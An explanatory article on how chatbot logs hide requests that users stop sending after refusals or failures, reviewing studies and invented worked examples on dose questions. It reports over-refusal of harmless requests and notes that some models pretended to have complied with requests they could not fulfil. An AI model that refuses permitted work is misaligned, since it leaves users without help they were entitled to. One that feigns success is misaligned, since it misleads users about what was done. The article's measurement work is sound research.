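# Estimating the requests that users stop bringing to a chatbot

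## What a chatbot's logs record and what they miss

A chatbot, or assistant, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run chatbots usually keep logs, which contain the text of each conversation, its date, the version of the model that replied, and an identifier that links conversations to an account or device. An analyst can use these logs to count what people ask for (the observed demand) and how often the assistant fails them, either by declining to do what they asked (a refusal) or by doing badly at a kind of task that is beyond its abilities (a capability gap).

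A chatbot's logs include only the requests that people send. People who find that an assistant won't discuss medicines may stop asking it about them. The log then contains fewer such questions and fewer refusals, so the problem looks smaller partly because it has discouraged people from asking. Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that the record stops at some limit. A shop's sales figures, for example, stop rising once the shelf is empty, even if more customers want the product.

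Product teams use these counts to guide their decisions. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, list completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores as the usual measures, along with a lot of manual reading. A refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of requests received, so a refused request that users stop sending disappears from both the numerator and the denominator. Developers also draw prompts from logs for preference training, in which people compare answers to the same prompt and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, remark that continual training on conversation logs tends to reinforce each platform's existing strengths.

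Companies seldom publish their logs, so outside researchers rely on a few collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) holds 1,039,785 conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models, and it identifies users only by a scrambled internet address. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) holds one million conversations with 25 models on a public testing site whose visitors were mostly hobbyists and researchers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses Microsoft's private Bing Copilot logs to follow about 12,000 users through six months of 2024. ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) holds 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots chose to put online through public links.

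None of these is a fair sample of everyone who might ask something. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users look most like the heaviest users of Copilot. Yan and colleagues add that people who know a researcher is recording them may change what they type. For example, users of a site that publishes transcripts seem likely to hold back questions about their own prescriptions.

### From a need to a line in the log

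Suppose a woman took a painkiller at noon and wonders at three o'clock whether she can take another. No company has a record of that need.

She also has some idea of what the assistant can and will do, and it may be wrong. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), formed their idea of the system from how their attempts turned out, because the system gave them few clear cues. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) draws together earlier research which found that users struggle to discover what a conversational system can do when nothing on the screen shows them, and that false beliefs about it may last. Users may expect too little or too much. Five of the 15 users in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023) thought that they were not using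 Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to its full capacity. The study also raised the concern that people who expect too much end up disappointed and use the device less.

Next she decides whether to ask the assistant. She could instead read the leaflet in the packet, use a search engine, ask the pharmacist or wait another hour. If she sends a message, the log begins there, so it has no direct record of what she thought or did in her kitchen beforehand.

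Even the first line of a log records a request rather than the need behind it. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) sorted 1,193 public conversations by what the user visibly asks for, because the need behind a request is often ambiguous. This difference can affect counts by category. A user who expects a refusal may send a milder request, such as a general question about how painkillers work, and a classifier will file it under biology.

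*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes five ways in which models in WildChat responded to requests they could not fulfil: they refused, answered with qualifications, steered the user to a different task, pretended to have complied, or attempted the task without mentioning any limit. These responses differ in how much they reveal about where the limit lies. A user who gets a refusal at least learns that this attempt failed, while one who gets a pretence of success may never find out, or may find out only after leaving the chat.

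The user next decides whether to rephrase, give up or go elsewhere, and the log often stops before showing which. The same study of misconceptions notes that a person may end a conversation because she has her answer or because she has had enough. The transcript can look the same in both cases. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 conversations in which people sought advice on buying something had no relevant message from the user after the reply, and none of the 67 contained the outcome. One user rejected the accommodation offered because of cost and distance, but the conversation doesn't show whether that person gave up the trip.

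The experience then shapes what she believes the next time she has a headache. Some evidence suggests that users settle into habits early. Zhu and colleagues followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that the way they phrased requests stabilised within a handful of sessions, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little. Neither study tested whether beliefs about what an assistant will answer settle just as fast, but if they do, a refusal in someone's first week would deter more requests than one in the tenth.

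### Four ways to lose a request

A user who leaves the conversation without getting what she wanted has abandoned the attempt. The log contains her request, and perhaps a refusal, but not what she would have asked next. She may leave for reasons other than the quality of the answer. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), abandonment was especially common among inexperienced users, who did not know that they could tell the chatbot what was wrong and have it try again.

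A user can also withdraw, meaning that she stops bringing one kind of request but keeps using the assistant for everything else. The clearest descriptions of this come from older voice assistants. Users in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) commonly kept using the assistant after a failure but dropped the task that had failed, at least for a short time. One user, whose text messages the assistant cut off, eventually stopped running into the problem because they barely used it for texting any more. In a log, the problem would seem to have gone away. Withdrawal is hard to detect because the account stays active and every measure of loyalty stays high.

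Leaving the service altogether is easier to see in the logs than dropping only some kinds of request, because all of a person's requests stop at once. Even so, Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that they have no definitive way of knowing when a user's last visit was. Someone who has been silent for two months may have quit, changed accounts, or had nothing to ask.

Some people never ask a chatbot for help because of what others say about it. In late October 2025, a rumour spread that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025) traced it through viral posts on Facebook and Instagram, many with screenshots of supposedly blocked questions. OpenAI had reworded its usage policies on 29 October. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* relayed the company's statement that the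 rumour was false and the model's behaviour had not changed. Some lawyers also believed the rumour and celebrated the supposed ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

None of these reports measured whether health questions fell, so the number of questions the rumour prevented is unknown. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. If even a small share of them believed the rumour, many questions would go unasked. A search of the logs for users who went quiet after a refusal would miss these people, because the assistant never refused them anything.

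In all four cases, the user may take the request to another service or person, which is called displacement, or may leave the need unmet.

Failures that are logged but unnoticed are a different problem. If the assistant gives the wrong interval between tablets and the user thanks it and leaves, the log contains both the request and the bad answer, and a careful reader could find them. Potts and Sudhof call such cases invisible failures. Better reading of logs helps find these failures, but it can't recover questions that nobody typed.

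### A definition of missing demand

For one category of request over one period, missing demand is the number of requests that the same people would send if the assistant handled that category well and they knew it, minus the number that they do send:

missing demand = requests they would send − requests they send

The second term is observed demand for that group of people. The first is a counterfactual, and no log contains it.

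In the definition, "the same people" means that the analyst fixes a group at some date and follows it, including those who later leave the service. Otherwise, an influx of new users with different interests could be mistaken for a recovery. The definition includes "they knew it" because people don't come back for an improvement they haven't heard about, so an unannounced repair may leave the missing demand unchanged. The definition covers only needs that people already have. If a new feature identifies pills from photographs and users start using it for fun, those requests are induced demand and were not missing before.

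A chatbot can handle a request well without answering it. Some questions about doses come from people who intend harm, and refusing those may be right. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the chatbot could have answered without harm. An estimate of missing demand does not show how much of the loss over-refusal caused.

A displaced request, such as a question taken to a pharmacist, counts as missing only if the person would have asked a competent assistant instead. Many people would have asked the pharmacist anyway.

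### Twelve weeks of dose questions

This example and its figures are invented. An assistant has 10,000 users. Each initially sends it one question a week about a medicine dose and one request a week about something else. The assistant answers all the other requests but refuses a random 40% of the dose questions. Each week, 30% of the users it refuses permanently stop asking it dose questions but keep sending their other request.

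In the first week, the assistant refuses 4,000 dose questions, and 30% of the people refused, or 1,200, stop asking it about doses. That leaves 8,800 who still ask. Each week, 88% of the previous week's number remain, because 1 − 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.88. After *t* weeks, the number of dose questions is *D* = 10,000 × 0.88^*t*, and the refusal rate over all traffic is 0.40*D* / (*D* + 10,000).

| Weeks elapsed (all figures invented) | Dose questions a week | Refusals a week | All requests a week | Refusal rate, all traffic | Missing dose questions a week |
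|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 5,997 | 2,399 | 15,997 | 15.0% | 4,003 |
| 8 | 3,596 | 1,439 | 13,596 | 10.6% | 6,404 |
| 12 | 2,157 | 863 | 12,157 | 7.1% | 7,843 |

The overall refusal rate falls by nearly two thirds in three months, although the model has not changed. Someone who watches only that rate may well credit the team that trains the model. The number of weekly users stays at 10,000 because everyone still brings their other request. Total traffic falls by 39%, which should cause concern, but in a growing service, requests from new users could easily hide the drop.

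Missing demand after 12 weeks is 10,000 − 2,157 = 7,843 questions a week. The unchanged assistant would have answered 60% of those, about 4,706. Users who withdrew therefore also lose answers they could have had, which is part of why the damage exceeds the counted refusals. The example is a favourable case in one respect, because it starts with nobody missing. A real service would already lack people put off by rumour or an earlier version.

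Splitting the refusal rate by category corrects the misleading 7.1% in this example, showing 40% for dose questions every week, but only because the refusals are random. Suppose instead that the assistant always refuses the same 4,000 users, perhaps because they take medicines that its rules treat as risky, and always answers the other 6,000. If 30% of the refused users stop asking each week, as before, only about 55 of the 4,000 remain after 12 weeks. The refusal rate on dose questions has then dropped from 40% to 0.9% because users have stopped asking 3,945 questions a week.

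## Measure how many users leave after a refusal or a failure

A log can still show what users did in the minutes after the assistant failed them. Some rephrase the question or send it again word for word. Others change the subject, and many send nothing more. An analyst can treat each reaction as a possible sign of abandonment, but some signs are much stronger than others. Users who rephrase still want the answer. Those who change the subject have probably given up on it for now, and those who send nothing more could have stopped for almost any reason.

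### Bank customers in 2017

Li, Yeh and colleagues counted these reactions in the log of a Taiwanese bank's chatbot (*A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, 2020). Customers used it on Facebook Messenger to convert currencies or ask about credit cards and loans. The chatbot was far simpler than today's assistants. IBM's Watson service predicted the purpose of each message, and the chatbot gave a prepared reply. Its failures were capability gaps rather than refusals. It either misread a message or apologised and asked the customer to rephrase.

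The log covered May to July 2017. After cleaning, it held 17,136 exchanges with 1,685 users. The researchers coded each exchange for whether it moved the conversation forward, and 9.4% did not. A quarter of typed messages failed in this way, compared with 0.4% of button clicks.

| What the user did after a failure (Li and colleagues) | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Tried again on the same subject | 35% |
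| Changed the subject for a while | 27% |
| Changed the subject for more than ten days | 13% |
| Left the conversation but returned within ten days | 7% |
| Left the chatbot for more than ten days | 18% |

People who tried again mostly rephrased, added words or repeated themselves. Dropping a subject for more than ten days is close to withdrawal, and 13% did this, nearly as many as left altogether.

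These shares depend on what the analyst leaves out. *When There is No Progress with a Task-Oriented Chatbot* (Li, Chen and Chang, 2019), an earlier paper on the same log, reported that 71.5% of failures led users to quit the topic and 28.5% led them to try again. The later paper excluded small talk and other messages outside the bank's services, and reported 65% and 35%.

With only three months of data, Li and colleagues could not know who had left for good, so they used a cut-off of ten days' absence. They chose ten days because about four fifths of the users who quit a conversation returned within that time. They checked the cut-off on users who had already been away for more than ten days before the end of June, and 94.5% of them did not reappear in the rest of the log.

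Users were more likely to leave after a second failure in a row (25.9%) than after their first (14.9%). Yet among the users who left for more than ten days, 45% did so after a single failure, 75% after no more than two in a row and 90% after no more than three. More users left after one failure than after two because many more people experience one failure than two. To predict how many users a given number of failures will drive away, an analyst needs the percentage who leave at each failure.

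How the chatbot failed also seems to have mattered. Some customers sent a follow-up message to explain an earlier one or to finish one they had sent half-written. When the chatbot replied that it did not understand the follow-up, more than half of these customers stayed away for over ten days. When it misread the follow-up and answered something else, the share was roughly half as large. Judging from the paper's percentages, there were only about 40 cases of the first failure and 18 of the second, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

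The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The average user had only 1.7 sessions with the chatbot, and someone who asks a bank about exchange rates before a holiday may have no reason to return for months. Li and colleagues do not report how many people stayed away after a good answer. Without that number, we can't tell how many of the 18% who left after a failure did so because of it. These customers could also use the bank's website, its app or a branch, so it was easy for them to stop using the chatbot.

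### When silence means success

Web search researchers ran into a similar problem earlier. They call a query abandoned if the user clicks on none of the results. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) recount in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* that search companies first took abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction. Then results pages began to show answers directly, so a person who wanted tomorrow's weather could read it there and leave without clicking.

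Li, Huffman and Tokuda, in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), defined good abandonment as an abandoned query for which the results page itself met the user's need, with no click or further search. They found that queries of this potential kind made up a significant part of all abandoned queries. The rate was higher on phones than on computers in all three of the regions they studied. (Search researchers use "abandonment" more loosely here than the definition above, under which a satisfied user has not abandoned anything.)

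A chatbot's reply is meant to be the answer, so good abandonment, where users leave because they got what they needed, should be even more common with chatbots than with search engines. A user who leaves after a flat refusal is less likely to be satisfied, since the refusal contains no answer. But if a refusal points someone with a question about a dose to the leaflet in the packet, that may be all they needed.

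### Failures without complaints

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to judge the chatbot's reply as well as the user's reaction. Potts and Sudhof had AI models assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose volunteers are not typical users. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tagged 62,557 of them (63%) as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user visibly reacted, and 9% contained failures of both kinds. Monitoring only for complaints and corrections would therefore miss most of the failures Claude found.

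Short conversations account for much of the 79%. In 63% of the sampled transcripts, the user sent only one message. These users had no later message in which to complain, so any failure in their conversations would usually count as invisible. In conversations with several messages, half of the failures were invisible. The replies also came from 2023 and 2024 models, and newer models failed far less often on a sample of the same prompts.

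The most common type of invisible failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing with their goal unmet and without saying that anything went wrong. This is very nearly abandonment as defined above. Identifying a walkaway is difficult because the annotator has to decide whether the last reply was good enough.

Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on only 49% of cases when they labelled walkaways directly from transcripts. Their kappa was 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Potts and Sudhof then split the task into two steps. Several models first tagged each turn for 63 specific signals, such as the user repeating a request or the assistant contradicting itself. The original two models then labelled each conversation from a short report of those tags instead of the transcript, and their kappa for walkaways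 rose to 0.81.

That is a large improvement in consistency, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. No one asked the users whether they had got what they wanted, and both annotators worked from summaries of the same tags, so a mistake in the tagging could lead both to the same wrong label.

An analyst can also learn very little about refusals from the study. Potts and Sudhof removed conversations in which the assistant refused at once and nothing of substance followed, most of which they attribute to invalid input. They also removed those that WildChat's own labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. A conversation in which the assistant flatly refused a question about a dose and the user then left would not be among the 100,000. The 79% therefore does not measure the share of refused users who leave without complaining.

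### Correcting an imperfect signal

An analyst who knows how often a signal is wrong can correct the total, even without knowing which individual cases it gets wrong. Two error rates are needed. Sensitivity is the share of true abandonments that the signal catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then

flagged = sensitivity × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

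and rearranging gives

true share = (flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In an invented sample of 1,000 conversations about medicine doses, a classifier flags 22% as abandoned. Its sensitivity is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, so the corrected share is (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20. This means users abandoned 200 of the conversations. The classifier caught 140 of those and wrongly flagged 80 of the other 800, for a total of 220 flags.

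The corrected total of 20% happens to be close to the flagged 22% because the classifier's two kinds of error nearly cancel. Over a third of the flagged conversations are false alarms, but the classifier also misses 60 real abandonments. The corrected total also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, the same 22% would imply that 26% of users gave up, and if it were 15%, only 13%. The correction also increases sampling error, because the formula divides it by 0.60. A margin of about 2.6 points on the flagged share becomes 4.3 points on the corrected one, not counting uncertainty in the error rates themselves.

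To find the error rates, the analyst needs to check a sample of conversations against a more reliable measure, such as users' answers when asked shortly afterwards whether they got what they wanted. The sample must include unflagged conversations, since the missed cases are among them. The analyst should also estimate error rates separately for refusals and answers. If the signal is silence, it will produce many false alarms after good answers and few after refusals, so using a single correction for both would distort the comparison between them.

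### Why refused and answered users differ

Even with a perfect signal, comparing how often users leave after refusals and after answers would not isolate the effect of refusal, because the two groups asked different things.

Another invented log contains 1,000 questions about how much of a medicine is dangerous and 1,000 about ordinary doses. The assistant refuses 800 of the questions about danger and 100 of the ordinary ones. When it answers, 10% of people who asked about danger write again, compared with 40% of those who asked about ordinary doses. A refusal lowers each figure by 3 percentage points.

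| Invented figures | Refused | Write again after refusal | Answered | Write again after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about danger | 800 | 56 (7%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Ordinary doses | 100 | 37 (37%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| Total | 900 | 93 (10%) | 1,100 | 380 (35%) |

The totals show a gap of 24 points, which is eight times the real effect. Most of the gap exists because people who ask about danger rarely write again, whatever reply they get.

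Weighting the answered conversations removes the distortion. If the assistant refuses a given kind of question with probability *e*, each answered question of that kind gets the weight *e* / (1 − *e*), which is 4 for questions about danger and 1/9 for questions about ordinary doses. The 200 answered questions about danger then count as 800 and the 900 about ordinary doses as 100, the same mix as among the refusals. In this reweighted group, 13.3% of users write again, compared with 10.3% of refused users, which gives the correct difference of 3 percentage points.

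### Using chance refusals as an experiment

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt one day and answer the same prompt the next. *RAW* ("refusal aversion in the wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this randomness to compare users who got a refusal with users who got an answer in ordinary logs. Where only chance decided which users got the refusal, a difference in what they did afterwards is due to the refusal.

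Kireyev began with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from a larger release of WildChat that keeps messages flagged by a moderation filter. The analysis treats each model in each pool as a separate case, giving 19 cases from 15 models and 354,127 conversations. It uses only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text is, because refusals are concentrated among them. An analyst interested in over-refusal may need a different filter, because harmless questions about doses could well score close to zero and be excluded.

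Another language model then labelled the assistant's first reply as a refusal or an answer. The outcome is whether the user sent another message in the same conversation.

The next step is to find nearly identical prompts. Software turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kireyev pairs refused prompts with answered ones that have close embeddings and similar risk scores. One request for fan fiction appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused it nine times and answered it once.

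Pairing throws away every conversation that lacks a good match, so the headline results come from a method that uses the whole pool. It trains two statistical models on the embeddings and risk scores. One predicts *e*, the chance that the assistant refuses the prompt. The other predicts *m*, the chance that the user would write again if the assistant answered. Each conversation gets its predictions from models trained on other conversations. If *Y* is 1 for a user who wrote again and 0 for one who did not, and *R* is the number of refusals, the effect on the refused conversations is

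effect = (1/*R*) × [ sum over refused of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered of (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*) ]

The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done if they had received an answer. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on answered users, weighted as in the invented example.

Kireyev works through one refusal of the fan-fiction prompt and the only time it was answered. The refused user had an *m* of 0.293 and did not write again, which adds −0.293 to the first sum. The answered user had an *m* of 0.371 and did not write again either, which suggests that the prediction was too high. With *e* at 0.497, the weight is 0.99, so this user raises the total by 0.367. Summing these contributions over all 36,410 conversations in the case and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives a fall of 13.4 percentage points in the share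 of users who write again.

The example also suggests how rough the predictions are. The assistant refused this prompt in nine of ten conversations, but the model predicted a refusal chance of about 0.5. If it had predicted 0.9, the answered user would have had a weight of 9 instead of 1. Ten conversations are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

The main text of *RAW* prints a different formula from the one given here. It is the standard estimator of the average effect over all conversations, refused or not, but the surrounding text describes the result as the effect on refused conversations. The worked example in an appendix uses the formula given here, and its total matches the published figure for that case. Another appendix refers back to the formula in the main text, so anyone reusing the method would be wise to check the released code. The choice of formula matters if refusals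 affect people who ask risky questions differently from everyone else. The number of follow-up messages a service loses to refusals is the effect on refused conversations multiplied by the number of refusals.

### What the refusals cost

Thirteen of the 19 cases had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The second and last columns of this table follow from figures in Kireyev's check on labelling errors.

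| Model and pool (Kireyev) | Would write again if answered | Loss after a refusal, in points (95% interval) | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky pool | 34% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky pool | 28% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky pool | 31% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) | 32% |
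| GPT-4o, general pool | 18% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) | 24% |
| GPT-4o, risky pool | 10% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) | 29% |

Refusals drove away between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have written again. The losses look small in percentage points because most users would not have written again anyway.

In some cases, an analyst who doesn't adjust for the prompt will greatly overstate the harm from refusals. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to write again than other users. Adjusting for the prompt reduced the gap to 3 points, which Kireyev could not distinguish from zero.

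GPT-4o appears twice because Kireyev tested the same version of it on two pools of WildChat conversations. One was a sample of general traffic, and the other deliberately included many more risky prompts. The analysis kept only prompts above the risk cut-off in both pools. The loss was 7.6 points in the first pool and 2.9 in the second, and Kireyev concludes that it depends on both the model and who is asking. That seems plausible, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it. Their intervals overlap, and if the pools were independent, a gap of this size would fall just short of the usual standard for significance. The losses are also closer in proportional terms, at 42% and 29%.

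The other six cases showed no distinguishable effect, for several reasons. GPT-4o-mini's estimate in the risky pool was a loss of 4.9 points, but the interval ran from a loss of 11.5 to a gain of 1.8, so a serious effect remains possible. GPT-4.1-mini's interval was very narrow, from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3, but this is not good evidence that refusals did no harm. Kireyev's figures imply that fewer than one in 40 of its users would have written again after an answer. When almost everyone leaves after one message, refusals can't lower the share who write again by much.

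For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused users were 8.2 points *more* likely to write again, with an interval from a loss of 5.9 to a gain of 22.2. Many of them tried the same request again. The same people wrote many of the conversations, so Kireyev grouped conversations by internet address. This made the margin of error about six and a half times as wide as it would have been if every conversation had counted as independent evidence. Without the grouping, the gain would have appeared significant. Anyone analyzing a company's own logs this way should group by account for the same reason.

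The models in these 13 cases date from 2023 to 2025, and their users were mostly enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev warns against applying the sizes to consumer products. The method is useful because an operator can run it on its own logs, and the labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

The method assumes that embeddings and risk scores capture everything about a prompt that affects both the refusal and the user's next move. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn the others. Partial refusals, in which the assistant declines one thing and offers another, are also hard to classify. For GPT-4o-mini's general pool, a second labelling model classed 82% of the supposed refusals as answers. When Kireyev used the second model's labels throughout, the three GPT-4 versions still showed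 large losses of 7 to 14 points, while Vicuna-13b's loss shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### From one message to a lost user

Kireyev measures only whether the user sent another message in the same conversation. If each refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, the invented assistant that refuses 4,000 dose questions a week loses 400 follow-up messages a week. The service may have lost more than 400 users or none, because people who close the window may return the next morning, and some who stay to complain may never ask about medicines again.

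Another message after a refusal seldom means that things went well. In the precisely measured cases, about 78% of the follow-ups that contained any text pressed the same request again, 8% were complaints, and only 10% moved on to a new topic. Kireyev argues that the measured losses are conservative because much of the apparent engagement is frustration.

The measure also errs in the other direction, because a user who opens a new conversation and asks again counts as having left. This may be common. In the three largest WildChat cases, between 77% and 84% of the matched pairs came from a single internet address. In one pair, the same user submitted a prompt twice in a month, dropping the conversation after the refusal and continuing it after the answer. When Kireyev allowed only pairs from different users, the estimated loss for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 11.9 to 27.6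 points. Those pairs were less alike, so the larger figure isn't necessarily better, but the estimate depends on how one treats repeat attempts.

The users still in the log are also those whom earlier refusals did not drive away. Li and colleagues saw something similar at the bank, where users who endured four failures in a row became less likely to leave. Suppose we change the invented dose example so that half of the 10,000 users have a 50% chance of giving up dose questions after each refusal, and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first week, 30% of refused users give up. If the assistant keeps refusing 40% of dose questions, about 340 of the easily discouraged users and 3,060 of the others remain after 12 weeks. At that point, only 14% of refused users give up. Anyone who started measuring then would conclude that refusals do about half as much harm as they did in the first week,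 even though no individual user had become more tolerant.

### Refusals with no answers to compare

The method depends on overlap, meaning that the assistant sometimes refuses and sometimes answers similar requests. As refusals become more certain, fewer answered conversations are left for comparison, and each represents more refused ones. The formula gives an answered prompt a weight of 1 if its chance of refusal is 50%, 9 if it is 90%, and 49 if it is 98%. With weights that high, one user's decision to write again can change the estimate substantially.

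The problem arose with Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta. It refused 68% of its risky prompts, and the predicted chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of the risky prompts. Although the log contained 1,608 refusals, more than in several of the cases that gave precise results, the estimated loss was 24.5 points with an interval from 12.9 to 36.1, too wide for Kireyev's standard. Leaving out the prompts that the model was almost certain to refuse or almost certain to answer lowered the estimate to 18.0 points, but that figure covers only the prompts for which either response was reasonably likely.

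More data won't help when the model refuses every request of a certain kind. If an assistant always refuses to answer dose questions from the same 4,000 people, as in the second invented case above, there are no answered conversations to match with theirs. The strictest refusals may discourage the most people, and they are the hardest to measure in this way. Before trusting an estimate, an analyst should check how many refusals closely match a conversation that was answered, and report the rest as unmeasured.

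A company could create the missing overlap by answering a random share of the requests that it now refuses. Kireyev points out that this is ethically difficult for risky prompts, since some people would get answers that the rules forbid. That objection is much weaker for over-refusals. If the company has concluded that a class of dose questions is harmless, it can answer a random half of them for a few weeks before it changes the rule for everyone.

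## Test whether users stop asking for the same thing later

To estimate how many dose questions the service loses in the weeks after a refusal, an analyst needs to know whether one bad experience changes what people ask later, and whether it also discourages them from making other kinds of request. The number of users who leave the conversation after a refusal doesn't measure this later loss.

In experiments, researchers have shown people an AI system's mistakes and measured what they then believed or chose. The results suggest that mistakes make people less willing to use a system. But when other researchers followed users through months of logs, most users' habits hardly changed.

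### What people do after seeing errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money people would bid to use an AI tool. In the study, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong, and the errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They had to write the instructions themselves, and each success earned them $0.50.

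The bidding rules gave participants a reason to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them. For each task, the software drew a price at random. Participants who bid at least that much used the tool and paid the drawn price, not their bid. They could miss a bargain by bidding less than the tool was worth to them, or overpay by bidding more. A person who cared only about expected winnings would therefore bid $0.50 times the chance of success.

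The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Under that rule, these bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. Participants had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, so a 40-point difference in performance changed the implied expectation by only 12 points. The bids may have been low throughout because people doubted their own instructions or disliked the risk. On average, though, participants were still willing to pay for a tool that had just failed half the time.

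Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Mean bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter, because with a standard error of about one cent, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to three cents, roughly the amount by which two extra errors lowered bids. The kind of error did make a significant difference on a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be.

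Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found clearer evidence that easy failures do more harm. They argue that people expect a machine to struggle with the same things as a human, so they take a failure at something simple as a sign of general incompetence. In one of their experiments, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard school mathematics problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and estimated again. Their estimates fell further when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. For typical easy and hard problems, the difference works out at about 5 percentage points. The participants' inference was misleading, because the 2023 version of ChatGPT did about equally well on problems that humans found easy and hard.

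Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, an American website for parents. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of human-checked answers. When it picks the wrong answer, the parent gets sound advice on something else. The researchers recruited 905 current or expecting parents and showed each of them five real exchanges between Dewey and other users, the first three useful and the last two useless.

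One group saw misunderstandings a human might make, such as advice on where in the car to install a child seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. The other group saw answers that parents had rated just as useless but much stranger, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question.

| After seeing (Dreyfuss and Raux) | Chose a link to Dewey over a list of articles | Asked Dewey a question within three weeks |
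|---|---|---|
| Understandable errors (451 people) | 49% | 3.3% |
| Strange errors (454 people) | 39% | 1.3% |

The gap in link choices is solid. The gap in later use is statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. The researchers recognised returning participants by their internet address, so they could have missed anyone who took the survey at home and tried Dewey elsewhere.

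This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring later requests, but both groups saw two failures, so it compares one kind of failure with another and doesn't show what would have happened with none. *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), the preregistered plan, mentioned possible extra groups that would see different shares of good and bad answers, but the published experiment has only the two. The plan also deliberately focused on potential users, who judged Dewey by other people's conversations. Someone whose own question went wrong might react more strongly.

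Raux had also hoped to check whether parents who saw the stranger errors would later ask more cautious, low-stakes questions. This would have come close to testing withdrawal, but confidentiality prevented the researchers from seeing what participants asked. Their result therefore concerns overall use of the chatbot and can't show whether a parent who kept using Dewey avoided one subject.

The kind of error mattered more to Dreyfuss and Raux's participants than to the people bidding on diagrams, possibly because the bidders had seen more results. The bidders watched ten attempts in order of difficulty, so those who saw errors on easy diagrams also saw the tool draw the hard ones correctly. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw a single result and had to guess the rest. If this explanation is right, a strange failure will do the most harm among people who have little other experience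 of the assistant. Anthis and colleagues saw a hint of this in an exploratory analysis, where the difficulty of the failed task seemed to matter to participants who rarely or never follow content about AI. But the two teams also measured different things, and the bids were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect from the kind of error.

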